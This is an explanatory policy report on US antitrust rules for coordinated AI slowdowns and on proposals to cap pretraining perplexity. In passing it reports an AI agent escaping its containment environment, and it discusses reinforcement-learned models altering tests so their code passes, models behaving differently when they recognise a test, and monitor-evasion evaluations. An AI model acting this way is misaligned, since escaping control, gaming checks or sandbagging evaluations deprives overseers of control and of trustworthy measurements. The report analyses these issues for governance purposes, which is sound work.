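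Earlier drafts protected less. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed a version in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while S. 5105 also protects the agreement to delay. This matters because labs gain little from permission to discuss a pause if they can't then agree to one. Latta's draft also required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and gave both agencies more discretion to decide that a company had forfeited its protection.

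### One warning and one delay under the bill

Suppose lab A notices 5,000 accounts sending similar requests to its model and traces the accounts to a Chinese developer. It gives labs B and C the accounts' internet addresses and coded versions of the requests. A court would probably find this lawful today under the rule of reason, but lab A's lawyers might take weeks to agree. Under S. 5105, the lawyers could approve such exchanges in advance as a defence against distillation, provided the copying seriously threatened national security.

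Lab B could then use the addresses to block the accounts. If its sales team used the addresses to identify lab A's business customers, lab B could lose its protection. The safe harbour would also not cover a list of the prices lab A charged those accounts.

A joint decision to stop serving a reseller would be harder to defend because it could count as a boycott, which the bill's protection for information sharing doesn't cover. The labs might instead describe the decision as a limit on who may use their models and notify the Justice Department first, but nobody can be sure how a court would rule.

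Suppose the two labs with 10 million subscribers discover that their finished models can help a novice make a biological weapon. They agree to delay both releases for three months while they build better safeguards. They must first notify the Justice Department of the danger and of the two models they are holding back. A subscriber who sued over the delay would lose if the labs could show they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk.

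The labs' internal messages would be important evidence. If an executive at lab A had written that the extra time would let it match lab B's prices and features, the labs might fail to prove that safety was their only purpose, and could then face the full $450 million. This gives companies a strong reason to keep commercial staff out of the discussion, but a lab can't easily decide to postpone its main product without consulting anyone who knows what the delay will cost.

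The general slowdown that Amodei proposed would be a harder case. The bill's clause on AI that improves itself covers the main danger in Anthropic's June essay, but the labs would still have to identify the specific risk and the scope of the delay. "Progress is too fast" might be too vague a description of the risk. A pause across several countries would also have to comply with competition law outside the United States.

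### Where the bill stood in December

Neither S. 5105 nor any similar exemption was in force in early December. The Senate had sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026) records no further step. A companion bill in the House had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

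Its supporters had also tried to put an exemption into a defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. The 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also lists water projects and forests in its contents.

Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning here that it was available for a later vote. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The committee's announcement does not mention an AI exemption,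 so it is no evidence that the measure survived. Any exemption in the text would still need final votes in Congress and the president's signature.

### The case for an exemption

The bill's sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against China. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, both senators talk about the theft of American technology, and neither mentions joint delays. Google endorsed the bill because it would help labs share warnings and work on common standards and benchmarks. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, also supported it. Such a broad coalition is good evidence of support for sharing threat information, but weaker evidence of support for a slowdown.

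A supporter from the campaign group Encode AI made a different argument, that labs allowed to coordinate would "lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption could therefore help show how much antitrust law keeps labs from sharing. If they still shared little after Congress removed the legal risk, outsiders would have more reason to blame competition.

Just Security gives an example of a delay that might benefit the public. A 2026 executive order asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose a lab thinks 90 days would be safer. If it offers 90 days alone, it reaches customers 60 days later than a rival that offers 30. Several labs could make the offer together without any of them falling behind, but their agreement would postpone the release of competing products, which worries antitrust lawyers.

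Just Security's contributors call antitrust fears "a central factor" in keeping labs from cooperating, but acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also contribute. Altman's reply to Amodei suggests that antitrust law doesn't block all cooperation, and a lab can pause on its own without an exemption, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The law matters most for binding agreements, which might keep labs from abandoning a longer pause.

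### Objections from officials and antitrust specialists

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. He argued they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". His administration also wanted American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which an American slowdown could make harder.

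Other critics think the labs want to protect themselves from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers that keep rivals from taking a company's customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

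Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on its terms. If the three largest labs stop for six months and everyone else carries on, smaller developers get six months to catch up. But suppose the labs agree that nobody should release a powerful model without $50 million of safety tests, and persuade cloud companies and large customers to insist on it. The tests would cost a lab with $10 billion in sales 0.5% of that amount, and a startup with $100 million in sales half. The leading labs could also agree to spend less on research, which would save them money without any of them losing ground to the others.

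In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists. Almost all opposed a special law, but most wanted the agencies to explain what labs could do. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Some past joint projects may have held back progress. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

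Another panellist preferred guidance because the agencies can change it easily as technology develops. That flexibility is also its main weakness, since the agencies withdrew the old guidelines without replacing them. Guidance also can't stop private lawsuits, so it would reassure a lab that mainly fears the Justice Department but not one that mainly fears being sued by its customers.

The panel also disagreed about whether existing law could handle a safety agreement. Some thought the rule of reason was flexible enough. Another panellist replied that the 1978 engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition, and that judges who began doing so would soon hear arguments for many other social goals. This panellist wanted guidance but no exemption. But if that reading of the case is correct, guidance alone could not protect a formal pause from a lawsuit.

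### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs want to represent every paying subscriber in the country, which greatly increases the possible damages. Suppose the slowdown costs each subscriber $2 a month for a year. One subscriber could recover $72 after the court tripled the $24 loss, too little to pay for a lawyer. Ten million subscribers could together recover $720 million.

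According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace their individual responsibility for safety with a private agreement. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that such agreements would make AI more dangerous, because companies seeking profit would control the safety rules.

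The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement existed. Four executives who support the same idea on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything, and companies that independently make the same choice don't violate Section 1. The complaint also relies on the July petition, but that was an appeal to the government, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together. Private messages in which the companies agreed on a date or a limit would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

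The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies' conduct harmed them. That could be hard, because a lab might release a model late for other reasons, such as a failed safety test, a chip shortage or an ordinary engineering problem. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company may have to spend years and a lot of money defending itself. The lawsuit therefore supports the argument that agency guidance would not protect labs enough, whatever the court decides.

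The plaintiffs, Felstead and one of the Chamber's panellists all accept that the government could set common safety rules, although they disagree about much else. Such rules, which Trump had just rejected, would limit every lab without requiring the labs to agree among themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the president took a milder approach. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here simply means AI. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the new name, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

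The accord's first deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves. A company can create a safety team or hire an auditor without delaying a product, so these steps raise far fewer antitrust problems than a pause. They also leave each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. An auditor with access to training runs could provide some of the verification that Anthropic wanted in June, but only if labs later agreed on something for the auditor to verify. The government's involvement would not automatically make that agreement legal, because courts do not treat informal encouragement from officials as an exemption from antitrust law.

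Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

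## A shared capability measure as a limit: the perplexity proposal

The White House accord commits labs to hiring auditors, but it sets no capability limit for those auditors to check. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a limit on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested measuring progress towards it with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

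### What Altman and Brockman proposed

Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A lab could pass each limit only after showing it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

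They argue that careful labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind. In September one of OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain it, and the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment under the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first outline, but until somebody fills in those details, a lab could endorse the proposal without changing anything it does.

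Government might fill some of the gaps. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules (Lehane, 2026). Without new legislation, a joint limit might also violate antitrust law.

### How perplexity works

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually followed. For N words:

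perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The inverses are 2, 4, 8 and 2, which multiply to 128, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely words. A model that gave every word in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

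Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The loss in the example is 1.21. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the two models' perplexities are 2.7 and 2.5.

Labs measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. They then teach the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

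### Pachocki's case for perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program can store text in less space by giving likely words shorter codes, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A word with a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, one with 1/4 needs two, and one with 1/8 needs three. The four words in the example therefore take seven bits, while a code that treated eight possible words as equally likely would take twelve. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

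He also argues that new abilities have tended to appear as loss falls. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and labs may not be testing for them. An ordinary benchmark measures only the abilities its designers thought to include, so a more general measure could give an earlier warning.

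But this uncertainty also makes it hard to choose a limit. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If labs set the first limit at 0.70, they would be guessing that the dangerous abilities appear only after models pass that score.

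Developers may not have long to decide on a limit. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same private code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a lab's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old one. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is short.

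Pachocki proposes that labs stay below a common limit until researchers reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors where it stands, which can make a close race more dangerous.

### Why two labs' figures are not comparable

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. A model might give each word of a standard legal notice a probability of 90% and each word of a poem 5%, which gives perplexities of about 1.1 and 20. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that covers 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model that predicts one kind well may predict another less well. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so Kaplan says readers can compare the shapes of their curves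 but not the heights.

Labs also divide text differently into tokens, the words or fragments that models predict. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 8. The other splits it into two tokens, with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2.8, although its prediction is no better.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic's models too early. OpenAI employees replied that this difference was easy to adjust for and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the adjustment is easy, because labs can divide the total loss on a text by its number of characters instead of tokens.

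Choosing a common text is harder, because it would have to stay out of training data and could not come from one of the labs. An independent body could write new text and run every lab's model on it, much as the government's measurement institute supplied new recordings to DARPA's speech teams. But it would need access to unreleased versions of the models, from before reinforcement learning changed them.

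Labs could avoid the comparison if each set a limit on its own scale, such as agreeing to lower its loss by no more than 0.05. That would tend to preserve the existing ranking, which the leader would like but its rivals probably would not.

### Four models with similar losses

Replying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures". He published the losses of Anthropic's models, from the first Claude to the latest internal ones, but argued that lowering the loss is only one way to make a model more capable.

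The figures below, from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models on one scale using their results on many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

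A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning explains much of these gains. It taught o1 and o3 to work through a problem before answering, but that skill does not improve their results on a test of how well the pretrained model predicts the next token.

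This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal of a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity may also be more informative now than it was when OpenAI built those four models. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, but pretraining has since improved quickly.

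OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan directly. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to change how labs spend their money. Suppose a lab has $1 billion for a new model and would normally spend $700 million on pretraining. If it reaches the limit after $400 million, it can put the other $300 million into reinforcement learning and still release a better model. The lab would have preferred the original split, so the limit would slow it somewhat but not stop it.

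Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score, which may differ from what the developer wants. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, so it is less likely to encourage such tricks. Kaplan's warning is still a prediction, since no lab has worked under a limit like this.

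Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a lab could also use the wait to find better training methods. When the limit rose, the lab could apply them all at once, so its next model might be a much bigger step than people were ready for.

### Limits on computation

Governments have more often based AI rules on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan confirmed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer.

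He thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computation has. A fixed limit on computation therefore becomes looser over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a lab limited to 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. A limit on perplexity would not loosen, because perplexity measures what pretraining achieved, however efficiently the lab did it.

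Outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic used, so a limit on computation would also need inspectors. The inspectors might find this limit easier to enforce, though, since they could count a lab's chips without learning its training methods.

Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to try out new algorithms. That supports the broader limit proposed in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026). It would restrict all the computation a company uses to improve AI's abilities, including experiments, and let the company use the rest for safety. Companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work toward the limit by mistake than miss work that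 speeds up AI.

| Limit on | Covers better pretraining methods | Covers reinforcement learning | How a lab might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes | No | Spend more on reinforcement learning |
| Computation per model | No | Yes, if the rule counts it | Find more efficient algorithms |
| Computation for all capability research | Partly, by limiting experiments | Yes | Relabel the research |
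| Scores on capability tests | Yes | Yes | Make the model do worse on the tests |

Amodei has proposed another way to slow research, in which labs would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. In late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself.

### When labs gain by looking less capable

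Labs want their models to look as capable as possible on an ordinary leaderboard, but a limit gives them a reason to make their models look less capable. Meta tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose the best score, whereas a lab close to a limit would prefer to report the worst.

A lab could gain a great deal by making its model's loss look slightly higher. Suppose safeguards are required below a loss of 0.75, a lab's new model has a loss of 0.74, and the safeguards would take three months to build. If the model would earn $100 million a month, making the loss look just 0.01 higher would gain the lab $300 million.

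Kaplan warns that labs could game perplexity, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a lab could easily worsen its score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. The lab could leave out training text that resembles the test, or choose a test text that is hard to predict. Held-out text, normally used to stop labs from training on the test, would still be useful for stopping them from excluding similar text.

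A lab could also make its model overconfident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on confidence. Suppose there are only two possible next words each time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How often its first choice is right | 80% | 85% |
| Probability it gives its first choice | 80% | 99% |
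| Perplexity | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Model B is right more often but has a worse perplexity, because when it is wrong it gives the correct word a probability of only 1%. Under a limit of 1.8, the lab could keep developing B but not A.

Davidmanheim replies that perplexity after pretraining is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Labs need accurate loss figures to guide their own research, and an auditor could compare these with the reported figure. Tests of finished models can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects this to become more common.

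Kaplan would combine several measures so that a lab could not escape the limit by manipulating one. He suggests a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would check the results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators would be much harder to mislead than readers of a published score, but Anthropic could still withdraw their access unless a law or contract prevented it.

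### Who may continue once the safeguards exist

A limit also affects how much labs invest in safety. Suppose a new monitoring system costs $200 million to develop, and being allowed past the limit is worth $300 million to each of three labs. If only the lab that develops the system may continue, it gains $100 million, so it has a good reason to develop the system but also a reason to keep it secret. If all three may continue as soon as one succeeds, each would rather let another lab pay. They could avoid both problems by splitting the cost, at about $67 million each.

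Pachocki's milestone refers to "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean one lab's ability or the whole field's. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, a limit that labs expected to last months could last for years, and the labs would face growing pressure to accept weaker evidence.
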